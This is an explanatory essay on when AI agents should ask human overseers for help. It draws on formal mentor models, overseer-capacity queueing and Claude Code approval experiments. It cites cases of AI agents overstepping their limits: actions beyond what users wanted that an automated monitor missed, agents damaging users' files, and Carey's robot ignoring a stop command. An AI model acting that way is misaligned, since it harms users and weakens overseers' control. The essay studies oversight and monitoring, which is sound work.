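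Some accidents can be undone, but only with a person's help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and needs a person to put it back. Their agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and is meant to ask for help only when it needs to. This approach suits damage that a person can repair, but not the leak of a client's plans to a competitor, which nobody can undo.

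### A model in which one mistake can be final

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, an agent faces T cases in turn. In each one it either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do, and the agent then does it. The payoff, μ, is the probability of getting through that case without a catastrophe, provided that none has happened already. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Because the agent has to get through every case, the payoffs multiply:

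Chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks therefore accumulate. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every case has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases, compared with 99% for an agent with a payoff of 0.99999.

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require both regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of decisions grows. The agent never observes these chances, so after a safe order it knows that nothing went wrong but not how likely a disaster was. It could learn something from a close call, but Dietterich notes that detecting one requires a causal model of what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently.

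The agent can therefore learn only by applying the mentor's answers to similar cases. *Local generalisation* is the assumption that this works for cases that are close enough together:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The number L limits how quickly an answer becomes unreliable as the cases grow further apart.

### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

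The first result is that, for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are problems in which its regret approaches 1. In these problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place the cases on a line from 0 to 1 and divide it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where local generalisation limits the danger to L divided by twice the number of sections.

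With L = 1, a million cases, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions (numbers added for illustration), the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess in those, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 cases. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

The proof needs more sections than questions, so that the agent has to guess, but fewer sections than cases. With a million sections, each wrong choice would do so little harm that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of survival.

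The sections represent a world with too many unrelated kinds of situation for a limited number of answers to cover. This is a worst case, and purchasing may be nothing like it.

### When the mentor's policy can be learned

The second result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every combination of answers. For example, the class of rules "buy if the price rise is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1. The limit can be set to give either "buy" or "hold" for a single order, but for two orders with different price rises, no limit gives "hold" for the smaller rise and "buy" for the larger one. In the proof of the negative result, the safe actions could form any combination, so the dimension grew with the number of sections.

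Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and no small group of inputs can come up too often. It also works for inputs chosen by an adversary if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor what to do in a small random share of cases, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. In the other cases, it draws a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. It then looks for the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose the same action. If that case is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

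Suppose the purchasing agent describes each order only by how much the price has risen, and asks if the nearest matching case is more than 3 percentage points away. Leaving out the random questions, six orders might go as follows:

| Order | Price rise | Proposed action | Nearest stored case with that action | What the agent does | Office's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Buy | None | Asks | Buy |
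| 2 | 3% | Buy | 2 points away | Buys | |
| 3 | 12% | Buy | 11 points away | Asks | Hold |
| 4 | 11% | Hold | 1 point away | Holds | |
| 5 | 10% | Buy | 9 points away | Asks | Hold |
| 6 | 2% | Buy | 1 point away | Buys | |

The fifth order is only 2 points from the third, but the office told the agent to hold the third. That answer is no evidence that buying is safe, so the agent asks again.

The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can add to the risk. If the agent makes at most M mistakes and always asks beyond a distance ε, the mistakes add at most L × ε × M to the risk. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but means it asks more often.

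Suppose the sixth order comes after the takeover. A 2% price rise is close to the 1% the office approved, so the agent buys without asking. It would have asked if its description of an order had included ownership and a sale to a competitor had counted as a large distance. Someone would have had to set this up before the takeover.

### When actions change later cases

In the first paper's theory, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the agent and the mentor are judged on the same cases. But a purchasing agent also has to get useful work done, and its actions affect the cases it faces later. Once a competitor knows the client's plans, every later order is placed in worse circumstances.

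The sequel covers both points. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same position but then goes their own way, so if the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven, the whole difference counts as regret. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are than the mentor's would be in those situations. They prove that the total over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. Since that regret approaches zero, so does the average per step. The agent eventually does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for an agent with infinitely many possible states, irreversible actions and no resets.

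### Whether the assumptions hold

The guarantee makes the agent nearly as safe as its mentor, but the mentor may not be very safe. A mentor with a payoff of 0.9999 in every case has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 cases without an irreversible mistake, and an agent that did equally well would have no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The purchasing office may not be that safe, because it knows little about the new owner.

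The mentor's answer also has to arrive before the agent acts. This is realistic for an order that can wait an hour, but not for a car that starts to skid. And as CoinRun shows, an agent may not ask in time even when its mentor answers instantly.

Another assumption is that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If every candidate policy considers only price and the office also considers ownership, none of them is right. The agent is then much like Carey's robot, whose hypotheses did not include the true one. The distance check could still prevent a mistake, but only if the distance reflects ownership.

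The hardest assumption to meet is that situations measured as close together carry similar risks. In the sequel's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the difference in millimetres is a poor measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description as long as it can tell when a case is unfamiliar. This is enough for the proof, but they acknowledge that the algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. They can't drop the assumption either, because without it catastrophe may be unavoidable even when the policy is learnable.

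Describing each case in more detail makes it likelier that the description includes what matters, but it also leads to more questions. If n is the number of features, the sequel's limit on the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following figures for a million cases:

| Features | Questions | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
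| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% |

These are upper limits, and an agent that started with records of past decisions could ask much less often. Still, Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The theory supports a policy of asking about unfamiliar cases, but a designer still needs a way to recognise them.

### Proposals for recognising unfamiliar events and conflicts

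Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for an agent that meets a situation outside its design. These include surviving without practice, coping with irreversible changes, and reacting before it is too late. They argue that no existing method meets all eight. Long deliberation may take too much time. A fixed fallback, such as a drone's return to base, abandons the task and works only if a designer foresaw when to use it. Deliberating up to a time limit and then falling back comes close to meeting them all, but the limit may not suit the situation.

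Wray and colleagues' own proposal borrows from *appraisal theory*, a psychological account of how people quickly assess events. The agent would judge how new and how urgent a situation is, whether it helps or harms the agent's goals, and how much control the agent has, then use these judgements to choose how to make the decision. If a situation is new, urgent and threatening, the agent should quickly do something safe, but if it can wait, the agent should find out more. A purchasing agent with a week's stock in hand would have time to ask a human if it appraised the takeover correctly. But when an order looks normal, the agent fails to recognise that the situation is new. Wray and colleagues present no implementation, so their claim that the method could meet all eight requirements is a hypothesis.

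The same researchers turn to clashes between rules in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026). They outline five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is.
3. Look for information that bears on it.
4. Propose and compare courses of action, and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check that the conflict is over.

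They illustrate the later steps with simulations of an uncrewed naval ship. In one, the ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard, and it may not have enough fuel to both find him and get home. Under a policy of weighing the two goals against each other, the ship sometimes turned back after spotting the sailor, which most people would consider a breach of duty. A policy of abandoning the search only if the ship had not yet seen him did nearly as well overall.

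In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can protect only one. Over 1,000 runs, the naval ship saved more ransom on average when it considered both the ransom at stake and the chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest or most valuable ship. The researchers then supposed that a memo had reported new water cannons on some merchant ships. When the naval ship ignored the memo, it sometimes protected ships that could defend themselves and left others exposed.

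These results show that extra information can improve the response to a conflict, but they don't show whether an agent would recognise one. The researchers wrote the conflicts into the scenarios and assumed that the relevant information was available. They also relied on their own view of what people would expect instead of asking anyone.

Their focus on rules suggests a check that outlier detection lacks. Before placing each order, the purchasing agent could compare it with every standing rule, including the one about keeping plans from competitors. This could catch the takeover even if the order looked normal, as long as the agent looked up who owned the supplier. But if the client had never written a rule about secrecy, the agent would find no conflict and place the order.

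## What the human overseer adds and what asking costs

Suppose the purchasing agent does notice the takeover and sends the office a question. The question helps only if somebody there has time to read it and judges the case better than the agent would have alone. Both depend partly on how many other questions the office receives.

### How many agents one person can oversee

Organisations faced this problem long before AI. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which matching problems with people who can solve them is costly. If every worker learned to solve everything, most would rarely use what they knew about unusual problems. It is more efficient for front-line workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who each help many workers.

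How many workers a specialist can help depends on how often they ask and how long the answers take. Suppose each agent passes up a share q of its cases, and a question takes the overseer a share h of the time an agent spends on a case. Then n agents use up n × h × q of the overseer's time, so the largest number of agents one overseer can serve is

n = 1 ÷ (h × q)

With h = 0.2 and q = 0.1, that is 50 agents. Halving either h or q doubles the number of agents, so making questions quicker to answer helps as much as asking fewer of them.

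In practice, 50 agents are too many, because questions don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from question to answer is the time an answer takes divided by the share of the overseer's day that is free. If a case takes an hour and an answer takes 12 minutes, an overseer of 40 agents is busy 80% of the time and answers after an hour on average. With 45 agents the average is two hours, and with 49 it is ten, which may be too long for an order that could wait one hour.

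Specialists also get more practice with rare problems. If one order in 1,000 involves a dispute over import duty, an agent that places 20 orders a week encounters one about once a year. Someone overseeing 50 such agents encounters one every week, so they have good reason to learn the rules.

This part of the argument is weaker for AI agents. Human workers each have to learn separately, but once somebody has worked out how an AI agent should handle import duty, copying the instructions to 49 others takes almost no effort. It therefore makes sense to teach AI agents more of the unusual cases than people, which leaves the overseer mostly with cases nobody has worked out. Even someone who oversees 50 agents rarely sees a takeover by a client's main competitor. The office may have no more experience of one than the agent has, but it knows the client's priorities better and has the authority to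 decide.

### Searching, working or asking

An agent that lacks a piece of information can often look for it before asking anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang study this choice in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, several agents each handle one purchase for the same manager, and each lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In every period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. If the agent finds the fact first, it withdraws the question.

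Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that a single search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

This falls with every failure, because each one is evidence that the records don't contain the fact. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the figures are:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds |
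|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% |

An agent that has finished its other work needs only to count its failures and compare the count with two thresholds. One tells it when to send the question, and the other tells it when to stop searching if the question is still open. With an open question and no manager available, another search is worthwhile if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of a period's delay ÷ a) > cost of a search

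where a is the chance that the manager is available in any period, so the average wait is 1/a periods. Suppose an answer and a period's delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and a is 0.5. The bracket then comes to 3, so the agent should search as long as its chance of success is above about 3.3%. By the table, it should give up after five failures.

When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for the interruption itself. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Six is one more search than it would attempt with the question already pending, because a late success would still avoid the penalty of 60.

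Other work can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. An idle agent loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may do better to search first. An agent with other work, such as comparing prices, can do that work while the manager answers, whereas searching first would delay it. In one of the paper's examples, a single extra unit of work makes it best to ask immediately, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions has a similar effect. In the same example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, although the manager answers more often. Judging agents by how seldom they ask would therefore give the wrong result in both cases.

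The model assumes that agents know p and α. Old orders are unlikely to show whether the client would buy from a supplier owned by its competitor, so p is close to zero for the purchasing agent's question. The agent should ask immediately and get prices from other suppliers while it waits.

### Which question to answer first

If several agents are waiting, it seems natural to give each question a score for urgency and answer the highest first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score based on each task alone gives the best order in every case. Their example has three tasks and a manager who is always available:

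| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135. When C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650. While the manager deals with B, the agent on task A searches and will probably succeed, which leaves the manager free for C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. A and B are the same in both cases, so any fixed score that put A ahead of B in the first case would wrongly do so in the second.

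One proposed design is a central controller that calculates exactly how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, then adds up these delays to estimate the cost of each plan. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

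These rules are crude baselines. Compared with a policy that weighed searching against asking for each agent but ignored the queue, the controller saved only 1.1%. The saving rose to about 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters mainly when many agents share one person. In the expensive-search settings of a trial with real language-model agents, the controller saved 11.2% when the manager was seldom available and nothing when the manager was always available. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely from set to set.

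In the trial, a script played the manager and always gave the right answer. The model uses the same assumption throughout, so it measures the burden a question places on the overseer but not the quality of the answer.

### What people catch when they approve every action

The most direct evidence on quality comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands. In August 2026 the company began to replace these requests with another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones.

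Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

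The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%. Having a tester review every command as well would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

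The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. In the earlier off-switch example, asking the office was better than holding the order only if the office approved fewer than three-quarters of bad orders, but these testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

One reason for caution is that the company was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. Another is that the setting was staged, and people may take more care with their own files than with a test environment, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful.

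A catch rate alone also doesn't show how good a check is, since one that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%.

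The company also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An AI model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't make people safe. He points out that the check still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people who approve hundreds of commands will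 notice a bad one, but the exact figures may not apply to other companies' staff or to other kinds of work.

### Why people approve so much

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if that share were harmless and useful. To show that people also approve dangerous commands, researchers have to plant one among the requests.

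*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A designer who used such a record to decide which actions no longer needed approval could be relying on approvals that nobody had thought about.

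Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had gone ahead automatically, in some cases because users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

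Someone who read every word of that request would still not know what they had approved. The purchasing office would not know either if the agent asked about the order without mentioning the takeover.

Developers who are careful in other ways make the same mistake. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use AI programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. People who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than people who didn't. That may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the finding doesn't support the idea that warning people is enough. The respondents volunteered and reported their own habits, so the 61% is only a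 rough guide, though it comes from outside the companies that sell the agents.

Most respondents to the survey said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising the agents mentally demanding. A figure such as h = 0.2 includes the minutes an overseer spends on each question but not this strain.

### Routine approvals and rare questions

The experiment tested people who had to approve one command after another. An agent that asks only when it has a particular doubt gives its overseer a different task, which the experiment didn't test.

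Asking about fewer orders can give the overseer more reason to read each one. Suppose one order in 1,000 should be stopped. If the agent asks about every order, an office that approves them all without reading is right 99.9% of the time. If the agent asks about only ten orders, including the bad one, the office should refuse one in ten.

A question can also contain more information than a permission request. The agent could write that the client's main competitor bought the supplier last night, that the order would reveal next month's production, and that the client could buy one week's supply elsewhere. The office could then choose between the options knowing that the competitor owns the supplier.

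Some evidence suggests that people respond to how informative a request is. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans are among the most informative things agents ask people to approve. Most requests in commercial products show only a one-line command.

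But the two percentages don't measure how well people judge plans and commands. The 39% shows that people don't approve plans automatically, but it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. A user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they would prefer a different approach, and there are usually more ways to improve a plan than a single command. Anthropic reports no test in which somebody planted a dangerous step in a plan.

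Asking less often may not be enough, either. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue can't explain most of their mistakes. A purchasing agent that asked only one question a month might do little better if it worded the question like a permission request. The case for rare questions depends on their also being informative, and there is less direct evidence for it than against routine approval.

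An agent that only rarely asks a human must also recognise which cases need a question. Having the agent routinely seek approval avoids this difficulty only if each request includes the fact that matters to the decision.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers evidence from real use on what the human overseer adds and what asking costs. It divides work with Claude Code into turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

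The study found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted it. The article's text doesn't state how much more often, but *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. If these second-hand figures are right, this ratio is also more than two to one.

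The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to collect test results or other diagnostic information, rather than to ask what the user wanted. A further 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that the agent had sometimes carried on when it should have asked. These categories are approximate because Claude itself sorted the cases.

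Earlier benchmark results showed that agents asked too few questions, and that the ones they did ask were often about things the user had already stated. The usage study doesn't contradict these results, since it counts only the questions agents asked, not the ones they should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

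Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Yet the share of turns they interrupted also rose, from 5% among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step, but allows that they may simply take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns, as the technology news site The Decoder observes, and nobody knows how many of those turns needed an interruption.

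Watching an agent and interrupting it suits programming because people can test code before they use it and undo most mistakes. It wouldn't protect the client's production plans, because the competitor could read the order before anyone in the office reacted. An agent has to ask before it takes an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its general programming interface are irreversible. The share would probably be much higher for a purchasing agent, since purchases are often irreversible. If it were just as low, and the agent asked about every irreversible action and nothing else, an overseer could read all its questions carefully.

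In the same data, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the tasks where people could add the most may get the least oversight.

### Losing the skill to step in

Asking the overseer fewer questions protects their attention but also gives them less practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in automated industrial plants, where a human operator monitors the machinery and takes over if something goes wrong. Skills fade when people don't use them, so years of monitoring may leave a once-experienced operator inexperienced. The operator also takes over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual.

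Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time to do this. In the purchasing office, a manager who no longer places orders may not know which suppliers have been slow this month or how much stock is left. She would have to find out before giving a useful answer, unless the agent included these facts in its question.

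Watching the agent more closely wouldn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The testers' falling catch rate fits this pattern, although the people in the older studies were watching for rare signals and the testers had a steady stream of requests to answer.

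Loss of skill also changes the estimate of how many agents one person can oversee. If agents improved until they referred 1% of cases to the overseer instead of 10%, the formula with h = 0.2 would give a limit of 500 agents per overseer. But the easy questions would be the first to disappear. If the remaining ones were harder and the overseer was out of practice, each might take five times as long, which would raise h to 1 and lower the limit to 100 agents.

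Written procedures can't make up for missing skill. Bainbridge argues that operators can't deal with unfamiliar events just by consulting procedures, because these don't cover every possibility. Employers rely on the operator to fill the gaps. She finds it ironic that they train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. A purchasing office that had spent years approving whatever matched its supplier list would be poorly prepared for a question about a supplier the list no longer fitted.

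Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Suppose the purchasing agent responded to late deliveries by ordering a little earlier each month. The production line would keep running, and nobody in the office would notice a problem until the delays became too long to absorb. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor for unusual trends as well as breakdowns.

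Her argument concerns industrial control, and parts of it apply less well to an office. The fine timing needed to steady a chemical process by hand probably fades faster than a manager's understanding of what the client cares about, because she uses that understanding in other parts of her job. So people in the office are likely to still judge well how much secrecy matters after they have lost the ability to judge suppliers.

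Bainbridge's main remedy is practice. Operators can control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, but trainers can use rare events that are new to the trainee and teach general strategies for solving problems with the information available. The purchasing office could do the same by placing some orders itself and rehearsing surprises that other companies have had. This would use up some of the time the agents save. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most practice, because their operators rarely have to step in.

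## Combining a procedure, a trigger for asking and a safe fallback

Even a purchasing office that keeps in practice can't give careful attention to every order, but an agent can follow the procedure on most orders and ask about the rest. To do this, the agent needs a *trigger*, which is a test it applies to each order to decide whether to ask, and a safe fallback for when nobody answers.

### Three policies on the same 1,000 orders

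Suppose the agent handles 1,000 orders, 20 of them novel (all numbers here are invented). The procedure gives the right result for every ordinary order but only half of the novel ones. The office, if asked, gets every ordinary order and 90% of the novel ones right. The trigger goes off for 60% of the novel orders and, wrongly, for 3% of the ordinary ones. Each question counts as a loss of 2 and each error as a loss of 100.

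- An agent that always follows the procedure makes 10 errors, which cost 10 × 100 = 1,000.
- An agent that always asks spends 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 on questions. The office gets 2 of the 20 novel orders wrong, which costs another 200, for a total of 2,200.
- An agent that asks on the trigger sends questions about 12 novel orders (60% of 20) and 29.4 ordinary ones (3% of 980). These 41.4 questions cost 82.8. The office gets 1.2 of the 12 novel orders wrong, which costs 120. The trigger misses the other 8 novel orders, and the procedure is wrong for 4 of them, which costs 400. The total is 602.8.

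Asking on the trigger is cheapest, even though the trigger misses 40% of the novel orders. The ranking changes if an error costs 1,000:

| Policy | Questions | Errors | Total if an error costs 100 | Total if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the procedure | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 2 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Ask on the trigger | 41.4 | 5.2 | 603 | 5,283 |
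| Always ask an office that is right in only 50% of novel cases | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

This is because asking about the 958.6 orders that don't set off the trigger would prevent 3.2 more errors, or one for every 300 questions. Each question costs 2, so asking about every order is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 600. The 41.4 triggered questions prevent 4.8 errors, so the trigger isn't worth having if an error costs less than about 17.

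All of this assumes that the office reads the thousandth question as carefully as the first. In the last row, constant questions cut its accuracy on novel orders to 50%. An office that approved everything without reading would be just as accurate on these orders, since the procedure is right for half of them. The client would pay 2,000 for the questions and still have all 10 errors.

The office's accuracy doesn't have to fall that far. With an error cost of 1,000, asking only on the trigger again costs less than always asking once constant questions push the office's accuracy below about 84%, provided it still gets 90% right when it receives only 41 questions. If the office stopped bad orders only as often as the testers of Claude Code refused dangerous commands (13.6%), always asking would cost about 10,640, more than never asking.

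The client can also adjust the trigger to the stakes. Suppose a more sensitive trigger goes off for 90% of novel orders, but also for 20% of ordinary ones. The agent then asks 214 questions, and 2.8 errors remain. If an error costs 100, the total cost is 708, which is worse than with the first trigger. If an error costs 1,000, the total is 3,228, which is better than with the first trigger or with asking about everything.

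Usually an error has the higher cost on only some orders. Suppose an error costs 1,000 on each of 50 orders that would reveal the client's production plans and 100 on each of the other 950, and that 2% of each group are novel. The cheapest of the simple policies is to ask about all 50 and use the first trigger for the rest. This takes 89 questions and costs about 773, compared with 837 for using the trigger on every order, 1,450 for always following the procedure and 2,290 for always asking.

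The trigger looks worse if it misses the most dangerous cases, which is quite possible because the orders it misses will tend to look normal. If an error cost 1,000 on any of the eight missed orders and 100 on any other order, asking only when the trigger fires would cost about 4,203, compared with 2,920 for always asking.

### Rules and judgement in Anthropic's constitution

The client can write the procedure, but the company that made the agent's model has already trained it to deal with gaps in its instructions in a certain way. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But it objects that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation",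 and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose.

Anthropic gives two reasons for its preference. The first is that Claude is highly capable, so people should trust it as they trust senior professionals, who work from experience rather than a checklist. The second is that Anthropic believes teaching a model even a narrow rule can affect its behaviour widely. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, might start to put protecting itself from blame ahead of people's needs in other situations too.

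The comparison with professionals is weakest in unforeseen cases. An experienced buyer would probably recognize that a takeover by a competitor mattered, but agents in several benchmarks failed to notice that they lacked something they needed. The claim about training is easier to believe. In its constitution, Anthropic presents it as its current understanding and offers no data, but in the exceptions study, what models learned from people's answers carried over to scenarios they hadn't trained on.

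Anthropic also lists three conditions under which firm rules make more sense:

- Errors would be so costly that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behaviour.
- The model's judgement may not be reliable enough.
- Without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

A rule against revealing production plans to a competitor fits all three, because a leak can't be undone, the agent may misjudge who will see the order, and a supplier's sales staff might try to talk it into sharing a forecast. The rule about the approved supplier fits them less well, because following it after the takeover could do as much damage as breaking it. The potential harm from errors therefore isn't enough reason by itself to follow that rule.

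In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop an action, however confident Claude is in its reasoning. Carey's robot lacked this disposition, so it could ignore a command to stop when its hypotheses did not include the truth. These are Anthropic's intentions, though, and the company acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to them.

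### Scope and side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the company's models, sets firmer limits for agents. An agent and its user must share an understanding of the agent's *scope*: which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects (such as spending) are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, and asks whether this is right.

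The agent must stay within its scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI adds that "No exceptions apply", so an agent that needs more freedom has to ask for it. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI warns against making the scope too narrow, because users who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit, which is the danger in the last row of the table.

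Within its scope, the agent should limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can undo by itself. For instance, when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it can offer to archive them instead.

To decide whether to ask, the agent should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question, much as in the threshold formula. Before asking, it should look for the answer in files or on the web, and it can do preliminary work while it waits for a reply. It doesn't need approval for steps that a request logically requires, but it should ask before taking steps that go beyond what the request clearly implies.

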